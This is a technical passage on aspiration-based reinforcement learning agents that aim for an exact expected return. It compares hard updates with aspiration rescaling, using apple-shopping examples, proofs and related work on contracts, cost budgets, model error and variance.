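An agent that violates feasibility may reach a state with no bracketing pair of actions. If it violates consistency, it can meet every aspiration it sets and still miss the user's target, because those aspirations have the wrong average.

### The hard update

The obvious rule is to subtract what has already come in:

E(s′) = E(s, a) − δ(s, a, s′)

A robot that aims for 5 apples and has just received 3 then aims for 2 more. Dumas calls this the hard update, and return-conditioned transformers such as Decision Transformer use it too. Consistency requires the amount received plus the new aspiration to equal the old aspiration only on average. The hard update is always consistent because it makes them equal after every outcome. But the agent then aims for the same total whatever happens, and that total may be unreachable after some outcomes.

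Dumas gives an example with a target of 10. The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent has already received 15, so its new aspiration is −5. It can't reduce its total, and the episode ends with 15. In the second, it has received 1, so it aims for 9 more and gets it, ending with 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have had to aim for 4 more in the second state instead of 9, ending with 5.

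The same thing happens on the shopping trip if the household wants 2.5 apples and the robot takes the bus. The ride itself yields no apples, so the hard update leaves the aspiration at 2.5 whether or not the bus arrives in time. Neither outcome allows this. At the market the robot has to buy at least 3 apples, and if the bus is late it gets none. The best it can do is to buy one pack whenever it reaches the market, which gives

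⅔ · 3 + ⅓ · 0 = 2 apples on average.

The robot overshoots by half an apple in two thirds of the episodes and falls short by 2.5 in the rest, so on average it falls short by half an apple. The shortfall is larger for higher targets. With a target of 4, the robot aims for 4 apples at the market and brings home 2.67 on average, although it could average 4 with the bus by always buying two packs.

Clipping the new aspiration to the next state's interval doesn't help. The aspirations would then be 3 at the market and 0 at the end of the day, which are both feasible but average 2 instead of the required value.

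### Rescaling

The basic algorithm uses a different rule, which Dumas introduced as aspiration rescaling. The agent first computes the relative position of the action-aspiration in the action's feasibility interval,

λ = (E(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)),

and then aims for the same relative position in the interval of the state it has reached:

E(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ · (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))

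For the bus, the interval is [2, 4] and the action-aspiration is 2.5, so λ = 0.5/2 = 1/4. The market's interval is [3, 6], which gives an aspiration of 3 + ¼ · 3 = 3.75. If the bus is late, the robot is back home at the end of the day, where the only feasible aspiration is 0. The average is right:

⅔ · 3.75 + ⅓ · 0 = 2.5

To average 3.75 apples at the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Over the whole trip it brings home nothing with probability 1/3, 3 apples with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/6.

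The new aspiration is always feasible because λ lies between 0 and 1. It is consistent because λ is the same for every next state, so it can be taken out of the sum:

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · V_min(s′) + λ · V_max(s′)] = (1 − λ) · Q_min(s, a) + λ · Q_max(s, a) = E(s, a)

The first equality follows from the Bellman equations for the two bounds. Repeating this step backwards from the end of the episode gives the guarantee for the whole episode. If Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a) are equal, λ is 0/0, but then the two bounds are also equal in every state the action can lead to, so any λ gives the same aspirations.

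If the agent had to clip the target to the action's interval, λ is 0 or 1. Rescaling passes that value on to every later state, so the agent must then minimize or maximize expected return until the end.

Dumas proves in the appendix of his report that the bounds don't have to come from the minimizing and maximizing policies. The proof requires a lower and an upper value for each state, and action bounds computed from them by the same Bellman step. So an agent can rescale between two more moderate reference policies and still hit its target.

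Rescaling also makes the agent's behavior depend on its history. With a target of 3.5 apples, a robot that walks arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3.5, while one that takes the bus arrives with 5.25. The first buys two packs with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 3/4.

### Where the amount received has gone

The rescaling formula doesn't contain δ, but it accounts indirectly for what the agent has received. Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a) include the amount expected on the way to the next state, while V_min(s′) and V_max(s′) don't, so rescaling from the first interval to the second removes that amount.

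Suppose that a neighbor always gives the robot one apple when it walks to the market. The interval for walking is then [4, 7] instead of [3, 6]. With a target of 5.5 apples, λ is 1.5/3 = 1/2, and the aspiration at the market is 3 + ½ · 3 = 4.5, which is 5.5 minus the neighbor's apple.

The two updates agree whenever an action has only one possible next state and yields a fixed amount δ. Then Q_min(s, a) = δ + V_min(s′) and Q_max(s, a) = δ + V_max(s′), so the two intervals differ only by a shift of δ, and keeping the same relative position means subtracting δ. In a fully deterministic environment, the hard update therefore works as well as rescaling and is simpler.

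Rescaling and the hard update give different aspirations when the neighbor is unpredictable. Suppose the neighbor gives the robot two apples half the time and none the other half. The average is still one apple, so the interval for walking is still [4, 7] and rescaling still gives an aspiration of 4.5 at the market, whatever the neighbor did. The robot then expects a total of 6.5 apples after a gift and 4.5 without one, which averages 5.5. The hard update would give an aspiration of 3.5 after a gift and 5.5 without one. Both are feasible at the market, so here the hard update hits the target too, and it keeps the expected total at 5.5 in either case.

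### Many ways to divide a target

Consistency is a single equation, but it has one unknown for every possible next state. Unless the intervals leave no room, many assignments satisfy both requirements. With the unpredictable neighbor and a target of 5.5, the two aspirations at the market can be any numbers from 3 to 6 that add up to 9. Some of the possibilities are:

| Rule | Aspiration after two apples | Aspiration after none | Expected totals |
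|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 |
| Hard update | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 and 5.5 |
| Aim as high as possible after a gift | 6 | 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Aim as low as possible after a gift | 3 | 6 | 5 and 6 |

All four average 5.5 apples. On the bus trip, by contrast, any rule that satisfies both requirements must give the market an aspiration of 3.75, because the end of the day allows only an aspiration of 0.

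To keep totals similar across outcomes, an agent could repair the hard update instead of replacing it. It would pick a common level c for the total, subtract the amount received, clip the result to the next state's interval, and adjust c until the expected total equals the action-aspiration. Such a c always exists for a feasible action-aspiration, because the expected total rises continuously from Q_min(s, a) to Q_max(s, a) as c grows. For a target of 4.5 apples, the plain hard update fails because it would set a target of 2.5 apples after a gift, when the market sells at least 3. With c = 4, the robot aims for 3 after a gift and 4 without one. The expected totals are then 5 and 4, compared with 5.5 and 3.5 under rescaling.

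The drawback is that the agent has to know all the possible next states, their probabilities and the amounts that go with them. To rescale, it only needs the bounds of the action it took and of the state it reached. This is a considerable advantage for an agent that learns from experience, as Dumas's did, because it usually has no list of the states it might have reached.

### Making up for the bus that didn't come

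A household asks for 2.5 apples, but a robot that gets to the market by bus aims for 3.75, to make up for the trips on which the bus is late. It does this even though it knows by then that the bus was on time on this trip. A person sent out for two or three apples would buy one pack.

The effect gets stronger as the bus gets less reliable. If the bus reaches the market in time with probability q, the aspiration there has to be 2.5/q, which is 3.75 for q = 2/3 and 5 for q = 1/2. At q = 5/12 it reaches 6, and the robot has to buy two packs every time it gets to the market. The same holds for an even less reliable bus, because the robot then has to clip its target. So a modest target can lead to maximizing if the agent picks an action that usually fails.

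If a household sends its robot out every week, compensation keeps the average right, but the household wouldn't lose much without it because the household adjusts each week's target to its stock anyway. If trips fell half an apple short on average, the stock after shopping would average 25.5 apples instead of 26, and the shortfall would not build up. If the task comes up only once and the bus doesn't come, the household gets no benefit from the extra apples it would have had if the bus had come.

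One way to rule out compensation is to constrain each branch separately, as Gan and Mandal do for costs. In their model, every state has a fixed threshold, and the expected cost from that state on must stay below it after every history that can occur. Separate constraints work for upper limits, but they would rule out most exact targets, since no policy gets 2.5 apples after the bus has failed.

### Promised values in contracts and games

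Economists had been carrying a value through time in much the same way since the 1980s. In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (1987), Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava studied an employer who can see a worker's output but not the worker's effort. The best contract depends in principle on the whole history of outputs. Spear and Srivastava showed that the employer can replace this history with one number, the worker's promised utility, which is the utility the worker can expect from the rest of the contract. After each period, the employer pays a wage and sets a new promise, both depending on the output.

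Here, consistency is the promise-keeping constraint. Suppose the current promise is worth 10, this month's wage is worth 2 net of effort, and half of all months go well. Without discounting, the employer can promise 9 after a good month and 7 after a bad one, because ½ · (2 + 9) + ½ · (2 + 7) = 10. Feasibility means that the employer may only promise values that some continuation of the contract can deliver.

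The employer has to use the remaining freedom to motivate the worker. The worker will only make an effort if it is rewarded, so the promise must be higher after good output than after bad. Unlike the employer, an aspiration-based agent has nobody to motivate, so it can divide its target by any consistent and feasible rule, such as rescaling.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the idea to several players in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). The players see only a noisy signal of each other's actions, and the theory tracks a vector of promised values, one per player. A set of such vectors is self-generating if each can be split into payoffs today and promises for tomorrow that lie in the same set, with no player gaining by deviating today. Every vector in a bounded self-generating set is the payoff vector of some equilibrium.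 The requirement that promises stay in the set corresponds to feasibility, and the split corresponds to consistency. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also found that, if the signal varies continuously, it is enough to use promises at the extreme points of the set of equilibrium values.

Chen and colleagues also work with extreme values in their games against an opponent. For each state there is a lowest and a highest average that the controller can enforce, and the controller's memory holds one of these two. How it updates the memory depends on who moved:

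- **After a chance move,** a low value stays low and a high value stays high. This is rescaling with λ equal to 0 or 1.
- **After a move by the opponent,** the controller makes its new toss between the two values of the new state. If the promise was 5 and the new state has the values 2 and 8, it picks each with probability 1/2.

This strategy achieves any target between the start state's lowest and highest values, provided the game is certain to end and no state's lowest value exceeds its highest. For objectives such as the total reward, it needs at most two memory entries per state. Its drawback, as with the single coin toss, is that the controller plays either to minimize or to maximize between draws.

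The paper also describes a controller that updates its memory without randomness and behaves much like the robot at the market. The controller has to make the probability of reaching a goal exactly 0.5. In each of n rounds, the opponent decides whether a small chance of ending the game early counts as a success or a failure. If the game gets past all n rounds, the controller recalls the opponent's choices, adds up the probability of success they created, and sets its own final probability to bring the total to 0.5. This makes up for successes that would have happened in branches the game has already left. Chen and colleagues prove that any such controller needs at least 2ⁿ memory entries in this game. This kind of bound also applies to an aspiration, even though it is only one number, because that number may have to take a different value for each history.

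### Budgets for an expected cost

In recent planning research, the most similar agents are those that maximize reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Many of them treat the limit as a budget that they update at every step, and they have the same problem with subtraction.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) presents a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and stores them in a tree. For every node of the tree, the planner estimates which combinations of expected cost and expected reward are achievable. It then randomizes between an action whose cost is below the threshold and one whose cost is above it, using the same probability formula as aspiration propagation. The cost of the drawn action becomes an intermediate threshold, like an action-aspiration. The planner divides this threshold among the possible next states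 by choosing the division with the highest expected reward, whereas aspiration propagation would rescale. The share of the state it reaches becomes its new threshold.

Two properties of the update correspond to consistency and feasibility. On average, the cost incurred plus the new threshold never exceeds the old threshold, and the new threshold is achievable if the old one was. Both properties hold relative to the planner's estimates. With enough simulations per decision, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most a chosen margin, however small.

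Kurečka and colleagues show that two earlier planners each violate one of these properties. The first, CC-POMCP, subtracts the average cost of an action without considering which state the action led to. In their counterexample, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent always incurs a cost of 1 or to one where it has a choice. The planner keeps its threshold at 0.5 in both states and incurs an expected cost of 0.5 in the second, so the overall expected cost is 0.75. To stay within the limit, it would have to avoid all cost in the second state. The agent would again be compensating for an outcome that didn't happen, this time by being more cautious. The second planner, RAMCP, sometimes lets its threshold grow so much that it effectively ignores the limit.

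The experiments suggest that the update matters, but they don't isolate its effect because the planners also search in different ways. In one task, an agent drives around a simulated Manhattan and decides which maintenance jobs to accept. With the longest computing time, RAMCP kept its average cost within the limit in about 25% of the settings and Threshold UCT in about 75%. CC-POMCP reached 94% by turning down almost every job.

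Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, consider agents that learn from recorded data and can't try things out. They also find that subtracting costs from the budget works in deterministic environments but not in stochastic ones. Their replacement starts from the lowest expected cost that is possible in the next state and adds whatever slack the agent had. Without discounting, and in the notation used here, it is

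E(s′) = V_min(s′) + (E(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)).

The rule adds the same slack in every next state, whereas rescaling adds more slack in states with wider intervals. With this rule, an agent that only takes actions whose lowest expected cost fits the current budget is guaranteed to stay within the limit on average. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that the resulting constraint may be stricter than necessary. In their gridworld tests with random movement, the agent got slightly less reward than the best possible policy, and the gap closed as the randomness decreased.

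The bus trip shows why a limit is easier to pass on than an exact target. Under this rule, the slack is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the new aspirations are 3.5 at the market and 0.5 at the end of the day. They are consistent, since ⅔ · 3.5 + ⅓ · 0.5 = 2.5, but the robot can't get half an apple after the day is over. It therefore gets ⅔ · 3.5 ≈ 2.33 apples on average and misses its target. If the number were a cost limit, the agent would just leave part of its budget unused. An agent with an exact target has to keep each aspiration between the lower and upper ends of its interval, and rescaling does that.

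Plain subtraction is still the right rule when the number is a budget that the agent uses up in each episode. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), an agent starts with a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. After each turn, the system subtracts the amount actually used and writes the remainder into the text that the agent reads. The training reward depends on how much of its budget the agent uses in each run. Using less in one run doesn't allow the agent to use more in another, so branches don't need to compensate for each other.

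## The guarantee, its proof and its conditions

An agent achieves an expected return of exactly E(s₀), the user's target, if it clips its target to each action's feasible range, randomizes between two actions whose clipped targets bracket the current target, and rescales the target on reaching the next state. This holds when the world model is correct, has finitely many states and actions, and contains no cycles, and when E(s₀) lies between V_min(s₀) and V_max(s₀).

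### The proof

Let W(s, e) be the expected remaining return of an agent that enters state s with aspiration e, and W(s, a, e) that of an agent that has chosen action a with action-aspiration e. The proof establishes two claims:

1. W(s, e) = e for every e between V_min(s) and V_max(s).
2. W(s, a, e) = e for every e between Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a).

In a terminal state the only feasible aspiration is 0 and the remaining return is 0, so claim 1 holds there. Now take a state s such that claim 1 already holds for every state that can follow it. For each of its actions,

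W(s, a, e) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + W(s′, E(s′))] = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + E(s′)] = e.

The first equality holds because the model is correct. The second follows from claim 1, which applies to the next states because rescaling keeps their aspirations feasible. The third is the consistency of rescaling, which holds because the rescaling formula is linear.

Claim 1 for the state s itself follows from the choice of p:

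W(s, e) = (1 − p) · W(s, a⁻, E(s, a⁻)) + p · W(s, a⁺, E(s, a⁺)) = (1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺) = e.

Repeating the two steps backwards from the end of the episode eventually reaches s₀, where e is the user's target.

We can check this for all targets at once in the shopping trip example. A robot that arrives at the market with aspiration e buys two packs with probability (e − 3)/3, so it gets 3 + 3 · (e − 3)/3 = e apples on average. If it takes the bus with an action-aspiration e between 2 and 4, its aspiration at the market is rescaled to 1.5e. It reaches the market two thirds of the time, so it brings home ⅔ · 1.5e = e apples on average.

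The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its bracketing pair. Dima and colleagues state more generally that the guarantee holds for any choice of action probabilities and any division of the target among next states, provided that both steps preserve the average and keep every aspiration feasible.

### What each assumption does

| Assumption | Its use in the proof | What goes wrong without it |
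|---|---|---|
| Feasible target | Ensures a bracketing pair in the first state; clipping and rescaling then preserve feasibility | No policy has the required expected return |
| Correct transition probabilities and expected amounts | First equality for claim 2 | The agent balances its aspirations with the wrong weights |
| The agent sees which state it has reached | Lets it rescale to the right interval | It may aim for a return that is impossible from where it is |
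| No cycles | Puts the states in an order in which all next states come first | The induction has nowhere to start |
| Finitely many states and actions | The induction reaches s₀, and each state has a highest and a lowest action value | The bounds may be infinite, or no action may attain them |

The model only has to give the correct average amount for each transition, so an unpredictable neighbor does no harm. The agent also needs a source of random numbers, as Chen and colleagues point out for their controllers. The environment must not respond to the random draws in ways the model leaves out.

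### Discounting, cycles and endless episodes

Many learning algorithms discount later rewards, so that an amount received t steps from now counts only γᵗ times its size, for some γ between 0 and 1. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* defines the return in this way. The Bellman equations for the bounds then contain γ · V(s′) instead of V(s′), and consistency becomes

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + γ · E(s′)] = E(s, a).

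Multiplying by a constant preserves linearity, so rescaling works as before and the proof needs no other change if episodes are finite.

If episodes can go on forever, there is no last state from which to work backwards. One can instead follow the aspiration forwards. Applying both steps n times gives

E(s₀) = (expected discounted sum of the first n amounts) + γⁿ · (expected aspiration after n steps),

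where the aspiration counts as zero once the episode is over. The agent hits its target if the last term goes to zero as n grows. With γ below 1 and bounded amounts it does, because every aspiration stays inside a feasibility interval and γⁿ shrinks.

Feasibility also prevents the agent from postponing reward forever. Suppose an agent can take one apple a day or none, forever, with γ = 0.9. Its interval is [0, 10] and its target is 5. Each day without an apple divides the aspiration by 0.9, so it rises to 5.56, then 6.17, and after six days to 9.41. If the agent skipped another day, it could expect at most 9, so it has to take an apple. An agent that ignored feasibility could keep skipping apples while its aspirations stayed consistent and grew without limit, and end up with nothing.

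The agent also has to find the bounds differently, by starting from a guess and applying the Bellman equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes bring that error below 1% of its initial size.

Without discounting, cycles can make the robot miss its target. Suppose the market never closes and the robot can wait there indefinitely. A robot that waits forever gets nothing, so the interval at the market is now [0, 6], and waiting has the same interval. A robot with an aspiration of 3.75 can therefore choose to wait, keep its aspiration, and repeat this choice forever. Every aspiration along the way is feasible and consistent, but the robot never buys an apple and gets nothing. A single coin toss between the maximizing and the minimizing policy avoids this problem, because each policy attains its value.

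The simplest remedy is to set a time limit and include the time in the state. The agent then can't return to an earlier state, so the original proof applies. The guarantee also holds if the episode ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does. Suppose each wait carries a 1% risk that the robot's battery runs out for good. To compensate, the robot's aspiration rises by a factor of 1/0.99 with each wait it survives. After 46 waits, the aspiration is about 5.95, more than the 5.94 that another wait would allow, so the robot has to start buying two packs with some probability. If it always waits when it can, it gets six apples with probability 0.625 and none otherwise. This averages 3.75, so the guarantee holds, but a household would hardly want the robot to behave this way.

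Chen and colleagues also require games that are certain to end, and they handle discounting by turning it into a chance that the game ends at each step. They also give an example of a game that may never end, where the controller can't hit some targets exactly even though they lie between its bounds. If the controller randomizes after the first step, the opponent can exploit the random outcome, and if it never does, the opponent can keep the game cycling. The controller can still get as close to those targets as it likes in this game.

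If an episode might never end and its rewards are not discounted, the return may be infinite or undefined. The user then has to add a time limit or a discount factor before a target for the return makes sense.

### When the model is wrong

The choice of p makes the average of the two action-aspirations equal the state-aspiration, whether or not the model is right. All the damage from a wrong model therefore comes in the other step, when the environment picks the next state. Let

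c(s, a) = E(s, a) − Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + E(s′)],

where P and δ are the real probabilities and amounts, and the aspirations are those the agent sets with its wrong model. This is the consistency error of one step. Substituting the formula into itself from the first step to the last gives

target − true expected return = expected sum of c(s, a) over the steps of the episode.

The equation is exact. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) proves the corresponding result for estimated values in general: the return that an estimate predicts for its own policy, minus the return the policy actually gets, equals the sum of the average one-step errors. For an aspiration-based agent, the prediction is the target. *Offline Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) has a version for environments with cycles, which requires that the policy reaches the end with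 probability 1. If an episode has at most N steps, it follows that

|target − true expected return| ≤ N · (largest |c(s, a)|).

Suppose the robot believes that the bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, but the real figure is 1/2. With a target of 2.5 apples, a robot that takes the bus aims for 3.75 at the market. It really gets ½ · 3.75 = 1.875 apples on average, which is 0.625 too few. The consistency error of the bus ride is

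(⅔ − ½) · 3.75 = 0.625,

and the purchase adds none. With a target of 4, the robot aims for 6 at the market and falls short by a whole apple, so the same wrong probability does more damage when more depends on it. If the robot mixes walking and staying at home instead, it gets exactly 2.5, because mistakes about an action it never takes don't enter the sum.

Errors in probabilities can have large effects in long episodes, because each one is multiplied by the difference in the return the agent still aims for. The standard simulation lemma limits how far the value of one policy can differ between two models. It applies here because the agent's policy hits the target exactly in its own model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace the usual limit with the smallest one that always holds. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that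 the return is at most 100, and the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at every step. The usual lemma then allows an error of 99, almost the full range of possible returns, while Lobel and Parr's bound is about 50. Some environments reach this bound. If an agent receives 1 at every step but its model omits a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that yields nothing, its true expected return is about 50 instead of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that improvements have to come from how one trains the model, since a sharper analysis won't shrink the gap.

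### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

The bound of N times the largest error is realistic when the errors all have the same sign. For example, the agent that wants 50 apples and buys one or none on each of 100 days may have a model that doesn't account for one apple in ten being rotten. It then buys 50 apples and keeps 45 on average, so 50 errors of 0.1 add up to a shortfall of 5. If some days instead yield 0.9 good apples per purchase and others 1.1, at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical miss is 0.1 · √50 ≈ 0.7 apples.

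In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) give a similar comparison for estimated values. With γ = 0.99, they construct two estimates whose one-step errors all have size 1. The estimated value is off by 100 when the errors all have the same sign, but by only 1 when the signs are random. Small one-step errors are therefore weak evidence of accurate values unless one also knows their signs.

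Random errors in a model can still lead to systematic ones, because the agent uses the model to choose. Suppose there are two equally good stalls each day, and the model's estimate for each is independently 0.1 apples too high or too low, with equal probability. A maximizer picks the stall with the higher estimate, and that estimate is too high with probability 3/4. The model therefore overestimates the chosen stall by an average of 0.05 apples per purchase, or 2.5 apples over 50 purchases. An aspiration-based agent has the same problem whenever clipping has committed it to maximizing. When the agent has to minimize, the model underestimates the chosen stall on average.

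Rescaling never corrects such errors because it relies on expected amounts, whereas the hard update subtracts the actual ones. In the rotten-apple case, an agent that subtracts only the good apples buys about 56 to make up for the rotten ones and keeps 50. It must start early enough, because if it leaves all its purchases to the last 50 days, it has no time to catch up. So the hard update can do better than rescaling when the model is wrong, even though it fails with a correct model if a target becomes infeasible. This matters most for agents that learn their values from experience, since those values are often inaccurate.

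### What a maximizer needs

A maximizer only needs to know which action is best. With the wrong figure for the bus, it still walks to the market and buys two packs, and it loses nothing. Dumas gives this as a reason why aspiration rescaling, which needs the right numbers, is harder to learn than ordinary maximization. If a model doubles every amount, so that it has packs of six apples instead of three, a maximizer behaves as before, but a robot that aims for 2.5 apples gets 1.25.

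A maximizer can tolerate many model errors that make an aspiration-based agent miss its target, but only while it still ranks its options correctly. If the bridge on the way to the market has closed and the model still treats walking as safe, a maximizer walks and comes home with nothing, when it could have averaged 4 apples by bus. Its worst-case guarantee is no better than the aspiration-based agent's, because Lobel and Parr's limit on what a maximizer loses by planning with a wrong model is twice their limit on the error for a fixed policy.

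### Computation and memory

Before an episode, the agent goes through every combination of state, action and possible next state twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds. The shopping trip has six combinations. A robot with 10,000 possible positions, 100 time steps, ten actions and five possible next states per action has 50 million, so it adds up 100 million terms, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. At each step during the episode, the robot clips its aspiration to ten intervals, makes one random draw and rescales once.

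Even if computing time grows only linearly with the number of combinations, it can grow quickly as the problem gets larger. Every yes-or-no fact that the robot has to track, such as whether the fridge is open, can double the number of states, so twenty such facts can multiply it by about a million. Maximizing by backward induction has the same difficulty, and aspiration propagation only adds a second pass. When there are several quantities to target, the agent also has to search for suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long this search takes, but in their experiments with random tree-shaped environments, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities.

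During the episode, the agent must remember its current aspiration. For example, a robot with a target of 3.5 that tosses a fair coin to choose between walking and the bus buys two packs on 2/5 of its visits to the market. A robot without memory could match its average by buying two packs with that probability every time. But to find that probability, it would need to know in advance how often it reaches the market by each route and with which aspiration. In a larger environment, this means working out the whole policy before the episode starts, which is much harder than remembering one number.

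### What "exact" covers

The guarantee applies to the average return over many episodes with the same target, not to the return of any single episode. If a robot takes the bus 100 times with a target of 2.5, its average return will usually be within about 0.4 of the target, and it gets closer with more trips.

Even the long-run average depends on what the probabilities in the model mean. If 2/3 is the share of days on which the bus is on time, repeated trips average 2.5 apples. But suppose the robot has heard of a new bus line and believes there is a 2/3 chance it exists. The model and the aspirations are the same as before. As long as the robot doesn't update its model, it averages 3.75 apples per trip if the line exists and gets none if it doesn't. The expected return of 2.5 is then only an average over what the robot believes, and no household's long-run average will equal it.

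## Spread of outcomes and target intervals

An agent that hits its target return on average can still miss it in every episode. Many policies hit the target on average, but they differ in how far individual returns fall from it, so an agent that is free to choose among actions can also try to keep its returns close together. It has more freedom if the user accepts a range of average returns instead of a single number.

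### Four ways to average 2.5 apples

The table compares four policies for a household that wants 2.5 apples, including the one that tosses a single coin for the whole trip and the one that maximizes with the same probability at every step.

| Policy | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss: walk and buy two packs, or stay | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 8.75 |
| Fixed probability at every step | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 6.52 |
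| Bus, then two packs with probability 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 4.25 |
| Stay or walk, then one pack | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.25 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the return and its mean. Because the robot can only bring home 0, 3 or 6 apples, and these have to average 2.5, the probability of six apples determines the other two. The variance is then

1.25 + 18 · (probability of six apples).

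For an exact policy, raising the chance of six apples raises the chance of none by the same amount. The stay/walk mix has the smallest variance of these policies because it never yields six, and the single coin toss has the largest because it never yields three. Their standard deviations are 1.1 and 3.0 apples.

### Keeping the action's target close

The SatisfIA group's simplest criterion for a small spread uses only numbers that the agent already has. It scores each action by the squared gap between action-aspiration and state-aspiration, relative to the state's feasible range:

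D(s, a) = (E(s, a) − E(s))² / (V_max(s) − V_min(s))²

The score is 0 if the action's interval contains the target, and it never exceeds 1. The idea is that a draw between two actions with distant aspirations scatters the return. On its own, the draw adds a variance of

(E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) · (E(s, a⁺) − E(s)),

and the total variance can't be smaller than this. In a deterministic environment the criterion works well. The agent that wants 50 apples over 100 days, for example, can find an action with a score of 0 every day.

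On the shopping trip the criterion picks the wrong policy. With a target of 2.5, staying at home scores (2.5/6)² ≈ 0.174, walking scores (0.5/6)² ≈ 0.007, and the bus scores 0. A robot that minimizes the score takes the bus, which has 3.4 times the variance of the stay/walk mix. The reason is that the score ignores everything that happens after the draw at home:

| Source of variance | Bus | Stay/walk |
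|---|---|---|
| Draw between actions at home | 0 | 1.25 |
| Bus on time or late | 3.125 | 0 |
| Draw between one pack and two | 1.125 | 0 |
| Total | 4.25 | 1.25 |

### Looking ahead with second moments

To count the later sources as well, the agent has to work backwards from the end of the episode. It can do this by averaging the second moment M, which is the expected square of the remaining return, and subtracting the squared mean at the end. Averaging the variances themselves would give the wrong result. For example, staying at home always yields 0 apples and walking to buy one pack always yields 3, so each has a variance of 0, but choosing randomly between them gives a positive variance.

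Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, credit the recursion for M to Matthew Sobel, who published it in 1982. They prefer it to a recursion for the variance because the equations for the mean and the second moment are linear, like the Bellman equations. Dima and colleagues adapt it to aspiration-based agents. For one quantity, it reads

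M(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′)² + 2 · δ(s, a, s′) · E(s′) + M(s′)]

M(s) = (1 − p) · M(s, a⁻) + p · M(s, a⁺)

with M = 0 in terminal states. The bracket is the expected square of a sum, the amount received now plus the remaining return. The mean of the remaining return appears in it as E(s′), because the agent's expected remaining return equals its aspiration. All values of M depend on the aspiration with which the agent arrives. If the amount δ can vary even between the same two states, the model also has to supply its expected square.

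At the market, a robot with aspiration e buys two packs with probability (e − 3)/3, so its second moment is 9e − 18. After a bus ride it arrives with e = 3.75, which gives 15.75. The ride succeeds two thirds of the time and yields no apples itself, so

M(home, bus) = ⅔ · 15.75 = 10.5, and the variance is 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25.

If the robot walks, it arrives with e = 3 and a second moment of 9. It walks with probability 5/6, so the mix has a second moment of 7.5 and a variance of 1.25, and so the recursion ranks the two options correctly.

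The agent has to compare pairs of actions, though. Dima and colleagues propose computing the variance that follows each action, which is 0 for staying, 0 for walking and 4.25 for the bus. These scores lead to the right choice here, but they omit the variance from randomly choosing between the two actions. If a delivery service that always brings six apples replaces walking, staying and delivery both score 0, but their mix has a variance of 8.75, and the bus would be better. The agent should instead weight each pair's second moments by the mixing probabilities and choose the pair with the lowest weighted average. On a plot of every action's second moment against its action-aspiration, the best pair marks the ends of the lowest line segment that crosses the target. A program can find this segment by sorting the actions, without trying every pair.

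The recursion takes more computation than the one-step score because the agent has to evaluate each later state once for every aspiration it might arrive with. In a long episode, the number of these evaluations can multiply with every step.

### Spread from dividing the target

The rule that passes the target on to the next state also affects the variance. Take the neighbor who gives a walking robot two apples half the time and none otherwise, and a target of 5.5 apples. The four ways of dividing this target between the two outcomes differ widely:

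| Rule | Aspiration after two apples | Aspiration after none | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim as high as possible after a gift | 6 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Rescaling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| Hard update | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| Aim as low as possible after a gift | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

Under rescaling, the total varies as much as the gift does. The rule with the smallest variance has the robot buy one pack after a gift and two packs otherwise, so it comes home with five or six apples. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn, however, that minimizing variance can lead to odd behavior. An agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the mean. For example, a robot that minimizes variance would throw apples away after an unusually large gift, if it could.

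### The smallest possible variance

Finding the exact policy with the smallest variance is much harder than finding any exact policy. Even deciding whether the variance can be zero is NP-hard. If all amounts are whole numbers, however, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can solve the problem with a linear program. They extend each state by the return so far and use the frequencies of these extended states as unknowns. In an episode of 100 steps with amounts between −6 and 6, the return so far can take up to 1,201 values, and the program may need a copy of each state for every value. Its running time grows with the size of the amounts themselves, and no algorithm can avoid such growth in general unless P = NP.

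An exact target makes the variance easier to minimize, because once the mean is fixed, minimizing the variance is the same as minimizing the second moment, which is a linear function of the frequencies. If the mean only has to reach some minimum, it can vary, and the squared mean in the variance makes the problem nonlinear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give only approximate algorithms for that case.

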